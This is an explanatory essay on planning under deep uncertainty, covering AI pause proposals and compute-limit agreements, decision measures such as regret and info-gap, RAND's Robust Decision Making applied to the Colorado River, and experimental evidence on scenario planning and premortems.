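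Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. No company has promised to go first, and the companies haven't defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

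The companies can reasonably say that none of them could write the rules for an international pause alone, but each could work out its own part. It could publish what evidence would make it ask for a pause, name the person who would decide, and explain how it would use its staff and chips during the pause.

Some of this may have improved since June. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who check safety from within the company. This helps answer who would notice a problem. Mowshowitz is more worried about what happens if the companies succeed. Many people in the field say they don't want to hand control of the future to AI, but he objects that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He thinks all the known alternatives to handover look even worse once a superintelligence exists, even one that shares human goals.

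The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge, because it campaigns against a race to superintelligence. One of its 37 indicators rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. That indicator is in a different category, so it doesn't explain the low grades for existential safety. The reviewers also relied on public documents and on a survey that only five of the nine companies completed. A company might have a better plan that it keeps private, but outsiders couldn't test it.

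### How much detail is worth having now?

Larsen thinks that plans without much detail are more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions, because nobody has worked through them even once. Putting the details into practice can also take years. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that slowing AI development would be worthwhile, but warn that their preferred approach will be impossible unless the government prepares now.

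Detail about a fast-changing technology soon goes out of date. In the 2026 conference version of MIRI's paper, Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times their limit. If the computation needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months, and without needing approval after about five and a half years. The research ban is meant to slow this decline, but it can't do so until it takes effect. If both governments signed the agreement in 2028 with the numbers from 2025, it would allow much more capable systems than its designers intended.

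Scher and colleagues therefore let the parties change the thresholds, both during negotiations and afterwards. This is sensible because planners can settle early who may change a threshold, on what evidence and how quickly, and set the number itself only when they need it.

Lead times are a good guide to what else to settle early. If a crisis makes A and B willing to sign a treaty, diplomats can rewrite the draft within months, but verification equipment, trained inspectors and new laws can take years. Work on these has to start before either government decides to sign.

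It also makes sense to start with the details that several plans share. MIRI's halt, Plan A and the agreement between A and B all depend on a reliable count of advanced chips, so a chip register would be useful whichever plan governments chose. Fist and colleagues similarly look for measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI is less dangerous than they fear. Their list includes verification technology and better technical expertise in government.

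Such measures can still interfere with each other. Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain influence in negotiations, but they also want to keep cooperation possible. If Friedman is right that Beijing would see an agreement preserving a large American lead as containment, extending that lead could make cooperation harder.

A long document, like a detailed story, can also give its writers false confidence. Planners might write 40 pages on how inspectors should seal a server room without noticing that A and B disagree about what counts as a breach. To guard against this, they can mark each answer to the six questions as settled, provisional or unknown, and work first on the unknowns that could stop the whole plan. For A and B, that means finding out whether B's courts would let the inspector in before deciding how long a visit lasts, because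 the rest of the inspection plan is useless if the courts would refuse.

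## How is a plan's robustness measured across many futures?

Planners can ask a lawyer whether B's courts would admit an inspector, but nobody can tell them how fast AI methods will improve over the next ten years or how much rain will fall over the next fifty. For questions like these, they can score a plan under many possible answers and combine the scores into a measure of robustness. Several such measures exist, and which plan scores best can depend on the measure planners use.

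### Five measures

Suppose a town has three plans for its water supply. Aqueduct would bring water from a distant river, Boreholes would pump it from the ground, and Combination would do some of each. The planners score each plan out of 100 in a wet, a normal and a dry future.

| Plan | Wet | Normal | Dry | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aqueduct | 100 | 80 | 0 | **60** | 0 | 50 |
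| Boreholes | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 | **40** | 60 |
| Combination | 75 | 60 | 30 | 55 | 30 | **25** |

A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any plan gets in that future. In the wet future, for example, Aqueduct scores 100 and Combination scores 75, so Combination's regret is 25. Its regret is 20 in each of the other futures, so its maximum regret is 25. Aqueduct has the best average, Boreholes has the best worst case, and Combination has the smallest maximum regret.

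In the formulas below, *u*(*s*, *f*) is the score of plan *s* in future *f*, *n* is the number of futures, and *t* is the lowest score the planners would accept.

| Measure | Formula | Better if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average performance | Sum of *u*(*s*, *f*) over all futures ÷ *n* | Higher |
| Worst case | Minimum of *u*(*s*, *f*) over all futures | Higher |
| Maximum regret | Maximum over all futures of [best score of any plan in *f* − *u*(*s*, *f*)] | Lower |
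| Share of futures that meet a threshold | Number of futures with *u*(*s*, *f*) ≥ *t* ÷ *n* | Higher |
| Info-gap horizon | Largest *h* such that *u*(*s*, *f*) ≥ *t* in every future within distance *h* of the best estimate | Higher |

Planners need these measures when no plan scores highest in every future. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that the best action generally differs from one state of the world to another. Planners therefore have to decide how much a good result in one future should count against a bad result in another, and each measure weighs these results differently.

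### The value judgement in each measure

An average lets a very good result in one future make up for a disaster in another. That may suit an investor with a hundred projects, but it is harder to justify for a town that could run out of water. An equal-weight average also treats the three futures as equally likely, although the planners don't know whether they are. If they split the dry future into two versions with the same scores, Aqueduct's average falls to 45 and Combination ranks first with 48.75, even though neither the plans nor the climate has changed.

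Splitting a future doesn't affect the worst-case measure, which is associated with the mathematician Abraham Wald and judges each plan only by its lowest score. It ranks Boreholes, whose lowest score is 40, above Combination, whose lowest is 30, even though Combination scores 35 points more in the wet future and 15 more in the normal one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers models that link the economy to the climate, says decisions made this way are often too conservative. They make most sense when nobody could recover from the worst result.

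The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that rates each plan by a weighted average of its best and worst scores. Planners have to state how optimistic they are by choosing how much weight to put on the best score. The town chooses Boreholes if that weight is below about 29 percent, Combination if it is between 29 and 55 percent, and Aqueduct if it is higher.

Planners who minimise maximum regret, a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage, want to avoid falling far short of what they could have had, but their choice can depend on plans they would never adopt. Suppose somebody proposes a desalination plant that scores 0, 0 and 95. Its maximum regret is 100, so it comes last. But it raises the best score in the dry future from 50 to 95, which increases Combination's maximum regret to 65. Boreholes, whose maximum regret stays at 60, now wins. Learning that the town could do much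 better in a drought is a reason to look for a better plan, but it is a strange reason to prefer Boreholes to Combination.

With a threshold, everything depends on what the town counts as good enough.

| Lowest acceptable score | Aqueduct | Boreholes | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 2 of 3 futures | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 40 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
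| 70 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Boreholes ranks first on its own if the threshold is 40, but last if it is 50. A threshold also doesn't reflect the size of a failure, so if the town needs 40, Aqueduct's score of 0 counts the same as a score of 39. Thresholds are still useful when the standard comes from outside the analysis, such as a legal limit on pollution. Analysts can also set a threshold for regret. If the town accepts regret of up to 25, Combination passes in all three futures, Aqueduct in two and Boreholes in one.

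The scores also depend on judgements, such as how to weigh a farmer's dry field against a household's water bill. No measure is best for every decision. Planners should therefore choose the measure together with the people affected, preferably before anyone has seen which plan it favours.

### How wrong can the best estimate be?

Yakov Ben-Haim, an Israeli engineer, developed info-gap decision theory for people who have an estimate but don't know how far to trust it. They decide on the lowest acceptable result, then work out the plan's horizon, which is how wrong the estimate could be before the plan falls below that result.

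Suppose a dam would supply a town with 100 units of water at a river's estimated future flow, and 4 fewer units for each percentage point the flow falls below the estimate. A recycling plant would supply 70 units at the estimated flow, and 1 fewer unit per point. If the town needs 60 units, both plans tolerate a 10 percent shortfall in flow. If it needs 50, the dam tolerates 12.5 percent and the recycling plant 20 percent. If it needs 65, the dam tolerates 8.75 percent and the recycling plant 5 percent. A higher requirement therefore reduces the shortfall each plan can tolerate, and can change which plan tolerates more.

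Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, is the method's most persistent critic. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) and other papers, he objects that the horizon describes only the area around the estimate. A plan might cope with any drought but let the town flood if the river carries over 5 percent more water than expected, which gives it a horizon of 5 percent. Another plan might fail whenever the flow is more than 6 percent above or below the estimate. Info-gap ranks the second plan higher, although it fails in nearly every dry future. When uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be little better than a guess, so planners have no particular reason to give extra weight to the futures closest to it.

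Sniedovich also argues that info-gap is mathematically just a form of Wald's worst-case rule. Ben-Haim accepts that the two are related, but replies that they require different knowledge. The worst-case rule requires planners to say how bad things could get, while info-gap only requires them to say what result they need. The two rules can also lead planners to different choices.

This is a good answer to the charge that the method is redundant, but it doesn't solve the problem of the bad estimate. In the agreement between A and B, one adviser may estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a dangerous system every four years. The agreement fails if the true figure is three years, so its horizon is about one year. If another adviser estimates that the halving takes one year, the agreement already fails at that estimate and has no horizon. The advisers have to settle their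 disagreement about the estimate before the measure is useful to them. Planners with several serious estimates can calculate a horizon around each, but that is close to testing the plan across the whole range.

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) applied info-gap and the RAND approach to the same climate policy problem and got similar but not identical recommendations.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

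Lempert and colleagues designed RAND's approach, Robust Decision Making, so that people would suggest plans and spot patterns while computers searched for counterexamples to the conclusions people had become attached to. Computers are good at this because their search isn't affected by how long people spent negotiating a plan.

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) demonstrates the method on the question of whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. Economists generally agree that a carbon tax would reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but they disagree about adding subsidies. The analysis has five steps.

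**Framing.** Analysts and the people with a stake in the decision sort the problem into four lists, known as XLRM:

- X: external factors that the decision-makers don't control. The climate study had 30 uncertain inputs, including the future cost of each energy technology and the damage from climate change.
- L: the levers they can pull. Here these were the tax and the subsidy, which gave four strategies: neither, tax only, subsidy only, or both.
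- R: the relationships that connect actions to results, usually in the form of a computer model. In this model, many simulated producers chose between energy technologies. They learned about a new one by using it or by asking others who had.
- M: the measures of success. The study used the value of the world's economic output and the level of emissions in the middle of the century.

The computer simulates every strategy in every future. The analysts had an enormous number of possible futures to choose from, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 that differed from each other as much as possible. Each future still had to fit the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use.

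**Scenario discovery.** Another algorithm searches the results for the conditions that best separate a plan's failures from its successes. One common choice, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box that contains all the futures. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side of the box, each time choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures. Analysts stop it when they can describe the remaining region in a sentence.

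They judge the region by two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the region, and *density* is the share of futures inside it that are failures. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a region of 150 futures contains 120 of those failures. Coverage is 120 ÷ 200, or 60 percent, and density is 120 ÷ 150, or 80 percent. A region of 400 futures might contain 180 failures, which would raise coverage to 90 percent but lower density to 45 percent. The smaller region gives a clearer warning, but if the planners fixed only the problem there, the plan would still fail in 80 of the 1,000 futures.

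In ordinary scenario planning, people choose the scenarios before they test the plan. Scenario discovery derives them from the test results, so people don't miss an awkward scenario just because they didn't think of it. They can still exclude it by setting the ranges of the external factors too narrowly.

**Trade-offs.** Analysts compare the strategies and show what somebody would have to believe to prefer each one. Suppose the town's wet and normal futures are equally likely. Aqueduct then has the best average if the chance of the dry future is below about 43 percent, Combination is best between 43 and 56 percent, and Boreholes is best above that. The town only has to agree on which of these ranges the chance falls in, as with any break-even probability.

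The planners revise the strategy to handle the conditions in which it fails, often by adding signposts and prepared responses, and run the analysis again. In the climate study, the combination of a tax and a subsidy was robust both by maximum regret and by the number of futures in which its regret was low.

Sometimes no strategy passes. Molina-Perez (2016) tested seven climate-technology policies against 12 climate scenarios, each combined with 300 sets of assumptions about technology. He looked for policies that met the temperature target without exceeding a limit on costs. When clean technology did not spread well to poorer countries, usually none of the seven met both conditions. Planners then have to invent another policy, accept a higher cost or relax the target.

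### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states, and Mexico relies on it too. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet a year equally between the upstream and downstream states, and a 1944 treaty promises Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

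In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began to study whether the river could meet these needs until 2060. RAND tried Robust Decision Making in a pilot, and the Bureau then adopted it for the Colorado River Basin Study, published in 2012.

The analysts combined six scenarios for demand, two for how managers operate the reservoirs, and 1,959 possible sequences of river flow to make 23,508 futures. Some sequences came from historical records or reconstructions of the ancient climate, and others from climate models. The Bureau's planning model simulated the flow of water through 12 reservoirs month by month.

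The study had many measures of success, including hydropower, wildlife and recreation, but two mattered most. The upstream states had to let at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow downstream, on average, over any ten-year period, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

Under existing management, the system missed these targets in many futures. Scenario discovery showed that the downstream states were in trouble when two things happened together:

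- The river's long-term average flow at Lee Ferry, where the upper basin meets the lower, fell below 15 million acre-feet a year.
- There was an eight-year drought in which the flow averaged less than 13 million.

The agreements promise 16.5 million acre-feet a year, so the river can run short even when its flow does not look small compared with the old estimates. In the climate projections, all of which were at least 2°F warmer than the past, flows low enough to cause trouble occurred when rain and snow were below 105 percent of the historical average. A warmer basin would therefore need more rain and snow than before just to avoid them. The analysts called this weakness "Low Historical Supply" because such flows had already occurred. That made it much harder to dismiss than the upstream states' main weakness, which appeared only in climate models.

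The states and other interested groups then put together four portfolios of measures such as desalination, recycling wastewater and saving water on farms and in cities.

| Portfolio | Contents | Result when the river's supply declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability Focus | Measures chosen to secure the supply | Joint fewest years with Lake Mead critically low, at $5.5–7.5 billion a year |
| Environmental Performance Focus | Measures chosen with more attention to the environment | More years with the lake critically low, at $4.75–5.25 billion a year |
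| Inclusive | Everything in either of the two above | Joint fewest years with the lake critically low, in the same cost range as Reliability Focus, with a risk of the highest costs |
| Common Options | Only what appears in both | Lower costs, but less ability to prevent shortages |

The Inclusive portfolio could do the most, but it contained measures that some of the groups might never accept. Common Options contained the measures that most of the groups agreed on. A purely technical ranking would not have shown this difference.

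In each future, a simulated manager added the states' measures in stages rather than all at once. Every year, the manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set values, the manager started the next measure on a list that put the most cost-effective first. The same portfolio could therefore lead to far more building in a dry future than in a wet one.

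Bloom (2015) later varied the trigger values. With more aggressive triggers, the manager started building earlier and the system missed its targets in fewer futures, but the range of possible costs was wider. He also tested two strategies without triggers. Keeping current management had the highest regret when flows were low, and building everything regardless had the highest regret when flows were high. The strategies with triggers were more balanced, though they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

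They did so partly because a manager can't tell from a few dry years how dry the century will be. Bloom simulated a future in which supply declined severely and followed an imaginary planner through it. In 2012 the planner saw a 50 percent chance of a decline, a 25 percent chance of a severe decline, and a 25 percent chance of no decline. By 2040 the planner had correctly ruled out the possibility of no decline, but still wasn't sure how severe the decline was.

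Bloom turned the results into a schedule. If the basin stayed on a dry path similar to recent conditions, the states would need measures totaling 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030. If the evidence then pointed to a severe decline, they would need more than 3.6 million in the following decade. But if the chance of a severe decline was around 30 percent, the portfolios would probably fall short, and the states would have to consider larger changes such as water markets and new ways of pricing. The states went ahead with the measures that carried the least regret and left open the harder question of larger changes.

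### What if the model is wrong?

If the Bureau's model had overstated how much water farms could save, all 23,508 runs would have contained the same error.

RAND's staff argued about this in 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands. The British fleet needed about two months to get there, and everyone knew which forces were involved, so sceptics of RAND's combat simulations challenged their supporters to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The supporters declined, saying that the models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful insight from an untrustworthy model could be.

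In 1993, Steven Bankes of RAND distinguished two kinds of model. The first gathers all the known facts into a tested substitute for the real world. The second, the *exploratory* model, shows what follows from many different sets of assumptions without treating any of them as correct. Like any stress test, an exploratory model can be useful even if none of its runs comes true.

Planners have more reason to trust the failures an exploratory model finds than the successes. They can check a simulated failure against other evidence and discard it if it depends on a quirk of the model. But when a plan succeeds in every run, the model may be missing whatever would make the plan fail.

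As in wind-tunnelling, the result depends on which futures the analysts included, so the share of futures in which a plan succeeds isn't its chance of success. The conditions under which the plan fails are usually a more reliable finding than the share of futures in which it fails.

Analysts can reduce their dependence on one model by using many. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembles 100 structures for models of the climate and the economy from earlier research. It finds the best policy under each structure, tests each policy across all 100, and selects the one with the smallest maximum regret. This led to faster cuts in emissions. But a single extreme structure can strongly influence which policy is selected, and any error common to all the published models would remain.

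Some models are too slow to run thousands of times, so analysts train an *emulator*, a fast statistical imitation, on a smaller number of runs. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) uses emulators to test packages of energy policies for India in thousands of possible futures. An emulator makes a wider search practical, but it also reproduces the mistakes of the model it imitates.

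Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues for using several models and continuing to learn, because experts and decision-makers are both sure to be surprised. He thinks relying on predictions in these conditions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions. His approach is reasonable, but it assumes that several credible models are available.

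### AI strategy without an accepted model

Seven states that disagreed about who should get the water could still use the same model of how it flows, but AI strategists have no accepted model of that kind. They disagree about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, whether safety research will keep pace, and how governments would react to an accident. In XLRM terms, they are unsure about the relationships as well as the external factors.

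The closest applications so far are in economics, where models of growth and employment already exist. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of futures. His model separates "horizontal" automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, from "vertical" automation, which improves processes that are already automated. He varied how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how closely tasks depend on each other. He judged each package partly by its regret and by how often it achieved the desired results.

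All the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. The right policy on horizontal automation was less clear and depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. Sytsma suggests moderately restraining horizontal automation if the government wants to maintain past growth and limit inequality.

That is a useful result about growth and inequality, the outcomes he measured. It can't show whether the same incentives would be wise if they also brought dangerous systems closer, because he didn't count that against a package. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a simulation of the American economy from 2025 to 2045, explicitly leaves out this danger. It estimates that the economy would grow 3.8 percentage points faster each year, on average, with autonomous AI agents than with AI limited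 to tools. But the scenario with agents assumes that people have solved the problems of AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), so a planner who relied on the growth figure alone would be ignoring the main reason to limit agents.

Other economists still work with a few scenarios written by hand. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) combine faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for the owners of capital, and examine how each combination would affect US government debt. They conclude that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. Robust Decision Making would be one way to look for such policies.

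Even a tiny exploratory model is informative about the agreement between A and B, which still limits each training run to 10 units of computing power. The model varies the computing power a dangerous system needs today, from 50 to 400 units, and the time better methods take to halve that requirement. The agreement fails if the requirement drops below the limit within ten years.

| Time to halve | 50 units today | 100 units | 200 units | 400 units |
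| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2 years | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 3 years | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 4 years | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 5 years | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The agreement fails in 10 of the 20 futures. A planner could describe the dangerous region as "the requirement halves in two years or less", a description with a coverage of 70 percent and a density of 88 percent. "Three years or less, and no more than 200 units today" raises coverage to 80 percent and density to 89 percent. A and B therefore need to know how much computing power a dangerous system takes now, as well as how fast methods are improving.

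The planners can then revise the plan. If they cut the limit from 10 units to 2 after five years, the number of failures falls from ten to five. Four of the remaining five are the futures in which the requirement halves every year, so A and B would need a different kind of protection there, such as controls on research. The lower limit would also block useful work in the ten futures where the original limit was enough. To compare the two versions fairly, the planners would have to count that blocked work too.

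The model is crude. If the requirement starts at 100 units and halves every three years, the model counts the agreement as a failure, even though it would break down less than two weeks before it was due to end. The model also leaves out cheating, third countries and changes of government. The five remaining failures don't mean that the revised agreement has a 25 percent chance of failing. But the model uses simple arithmetic that A and B could both accept, and they could use similar arithmetic to estimate the number of chips a country could hide or the number of inspectors needed.

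Some supporters of exploratory modelling propose simulating companies, governments and other actors as separate agents that respond to each other, and using an algorithm to search for policies that work in tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks could adapt an open-source version to their own plans. The model's variables might include whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, whether Taiwan's chip factories survive, and whether the United States has built its own.

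Somebody has to write the rules for how a simulated president responds to a blockade, and if those rules are wrong, the computer will explore tens of thousands of futures that all contain the same mistake. Language models could play the officials instead, as they can in wargames, but the same doubts about how realistic their choices are would apply. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) argues that the deepest value of such simulations for policy is in helping people explore, because using one can change how they understand the problem as well as which solution they prefer. On that view, a simulated minister's odd decision is useful if it makes a planner notice a missing rule, even if no real minister would make that decision.

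Forecasts can at least help set the ranges for such a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using them to structure scenarios and warns against optimising a plan around a single estimate. It also recommends asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different diplomatic strategy. The answers would help modellers fill in the list of relationships, where they currently have the least evidence.

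Sharing a model would save think tanks a lot of work, but it would also make their plans less independent. Now, if one group overlooks a danger, another may have prepared for it by chance. If they all built on the same model, they could all overlook it.

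## Do these methods improve plans and judgement?

Much of the case for these methods rests on success stories, such as Shell's use of oil scenarios. In another, managers at the delivery company UPS decided to invest in retail shops after studying a scenario called "Brave New World", in which markets were deregulated and global. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* calls such examples anecdotal, and nobody knows what UPS would have done without the scenario. Experiments provide better evidence. The most relevant ones test scenarios and premortems, but nearly all measure immediate changes in people's judgement, not what happens to their plans afterwards.

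### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

Planners who are too sure of a forecast prepare for too few futures. Researchers can measure confidence by asking for a range, such as the lowest and highest profit margin a manager thinks likely. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to give ranges for figures they knew something about, such as a company's market share. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, so they had become less confident.

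Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the results may differ because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subject, or because he had no control group. Without a control group, it's hard to rule out that the students widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question twice.

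Phadnis and colleagues tested experts instead of students, in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies. The agencies chose real investments to assess, such as ports, highways and rail lines, and told participants that their answers would inform the next 30 years of planning. Each expert studied one scenario in a group, then heard how the other groups had judged the same investments under different scenarios. In two of the workshops, the experts recorded before and after this exercise whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.

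After using scenarios, experts at an ocean port changed 69.5 percent of their 285 judgements about investments, but their average confidence only rose from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. Experts at a state transport department changed 55 percent of 343 judgements, again with no significant overall change in confidence. These results suggest that scenarios do not reliably reduce overconfidence. It is not known whether the experts were overconfident to begin with, because it will take decades to find out which investments were worthwhile.

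### How scenarios change people's choices

Scenarios had no consistent effect on the experts' confidence, but they did change what the experts recommended. After studying one scenario, the experts at the port changed 62 judgements about investments their group had found useful in that scenario, and 63 percent of those changes favoured the investment. They changed 70 judgements about investments the group had found wasteful, and 69 percent of those changes were against the investment.

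The questionnaire asked whether the agency should make the investment, not whether it would pay off in that scenario. The researchers randomly assigned the scenarios within each type of organisation, so experts had no reason to think theirs was more likely than the others. A planner who tests a plan against only one scenario may therefore start to plan for that scenario without noticing.

In both workshops, the experts who were most certain beforehand changed their judgements least, revising only about 36 percent of those they had made with the highest confidence. This is partly because the scale left them no room to become more confident. But if these experts were overconfident, the scenarios had the least effect on the judgements that most needed correcting.

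In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. Before the exercise, they chose the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, 65 percent of the time. Afterwards, they chose it 50 percent of the time, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent. This is encouraging for advocates of adaptive plans, but the experts may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for, because the questionnaire pointed out how flexible each option was and there was no control group. The 351 answers also came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than it would be with 351 independent answers.

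Showing that scenario planning improves decisions is harder than showing that it changes them. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are described. For example, people may approve a project described as having an 80 percent chance of success but reject it when told it has a 20 percent chance of failure. Scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The evidence on decision quality is weaker than the evidence on framing because, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students assessed their own decisions. People who have just completed an elaborate exercise may feel they decided well even if they didn't.

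*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a more direct test, a business simulation game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. It reports that players who imagined several futures were better able to switch, because they came to believe in a new strategy, and that the size of the benefit depended on how well they had been doing. But outside a game designed to reward switching, a strategy that seems to have stopped working may only have had a bad year, and a method that makes managers more willing to abandon it could do harm.

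### Why a detailed story can mislead

People who imagine an event, or explain how it could happen, afterwards tend to think it is more likely because it comes to mind more easily. Markman and Dyczewski's *Mental Simulation* describes this as a trade-off, because imagining the future also helps people notice obstacles and prepare for them.

Imagining several futures can lead experts to overestimate their combined probability. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on almost 20 years of experts' predictions. In separate experiments, he had experts work through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have broken away. The probabilities they then gave the different outcomes added up to more than one, even though only one outcome could happen. Experts who drew on many different ideas were usually better forecasters, but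 they made this mistake more than the others, perhaps because they could think of a convincing route to almost any outcome.

Suppose A's planners consider where the agreement on computing power might stand in ten years. They give each outcome a probability, write a detailed story about each, and then estimate the probabilities again.

| Outcome | First estimate | After writing the stories | Scaled to add up to 100% |
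| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agreement holds | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| The two states replace it with a new one | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| It collapses | 20% | 45% | 30% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **150%** | **100%** |

If the planners trusted the middle estimates, they would think it fair to pay $60, $45 and $45 for three insurance policies, each paying $100 if a different one of the outcomes occurs. They would spend $150 and get back $100 whatever happened. Scaling the estimates down to total 100% fixes this, but the chance of collapse is still 1.5 times the first estimate. The planners need to ask whether writing the story gave them new evidence or just a clearer picture.

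*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports on analysts who estimated probabilities, some of them using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique in which people compare each piece of evidence with every explanation. The technique didn't improve their accuracy, but the average error fell by 61 percent when the researchers adjusted the estimates to add up properly and then averaged them across analysts. Forecasters can also learn to check the total themselves. In a later forecasting project, some participants received scenario training that included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent, while others learned probabilistic reasoning. The programme took less than an hour a year, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare case of training that improves judgement.

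Adding detail to a scenario causes a related error, the *conjunction fallacy*. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations was. The second group gave a higher probability, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first.

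The same thing could easily happen with a story about the agreement:

| Description | Share of the cases in the row above | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B leaves the agreement within ten years | | 30% |
| It does so under a new leader | 50% | 15% |
| The new leader accuses A's inspectors of spying | 40% | 6% |
| The new leader expels them in the sixth year | 20% | 1.2% |

The last version is one twenty-fifth as likely as the first, but it may sound more convincing because it includes a motive and a sequence of events. It is also more useful for finding flaws, since a planner who read only the first row would be unlikely to think of protecting inspectors from accusations of spying. Planners can use the detailed version to look for problems and the general one to judge how much to spend on them.

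Schoemaker thinks scenario planning works by using one bias to counter another. People who are too sure of one future come to find several others more plausible than they should, which makes them less overconfident. This could explain the wider ranges he found, but the two errors may not be the same size.

A story about a plan's success can also make its timing too optimistic. *Backward planning* explains that people often predict how long a task will take by imagining the steps to a successful finish, in an idealised sequence that leaves things out. In a study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), students expected on average to finish their theses in 34 days, or in 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took over 55. Someone who writes a plan out year by year is likely to make the same mistake, even with some setbacks included, and should check the dates against how long similar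 projects have taken.

### What premortems improve

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why, which might seem to avoid this optimism. Supporters often say it makes people 30 percent better at identifying risks, a figure that comes from an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). Klein described the experiment as showing that people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" rose by 30 percent.

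*The premortem*, by Collins, compares this claim with the original study, in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could have been important or useless. They also didn't test the premortem, which Klein developed later.

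In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem on 178 university students, who each used one of five procedures to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Those who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. Their confidence also recovered the most when they then thought of solutions. We can't tell from the students' confidence whether either change was an improvement, because that depends on how good the plan was and whether the solutions would have worked.

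The most informative experiment that Collins describes assessed the quality of the results. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo a fuse that would set it off near its target as well as on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which technique a team had used. Because the plan came from a real project, the panel could also check the risks against what had gone wrong.

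The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did, and they suggested more effective changes. They were also more likely to find the serious, hard-to-predict problems that people had missed in the original project. This is the best evidence that premortems find real flaws. But the experiment had only 101 people in about 20 teams, used one engineering problem, and didn't have any team carry out its revised plan.

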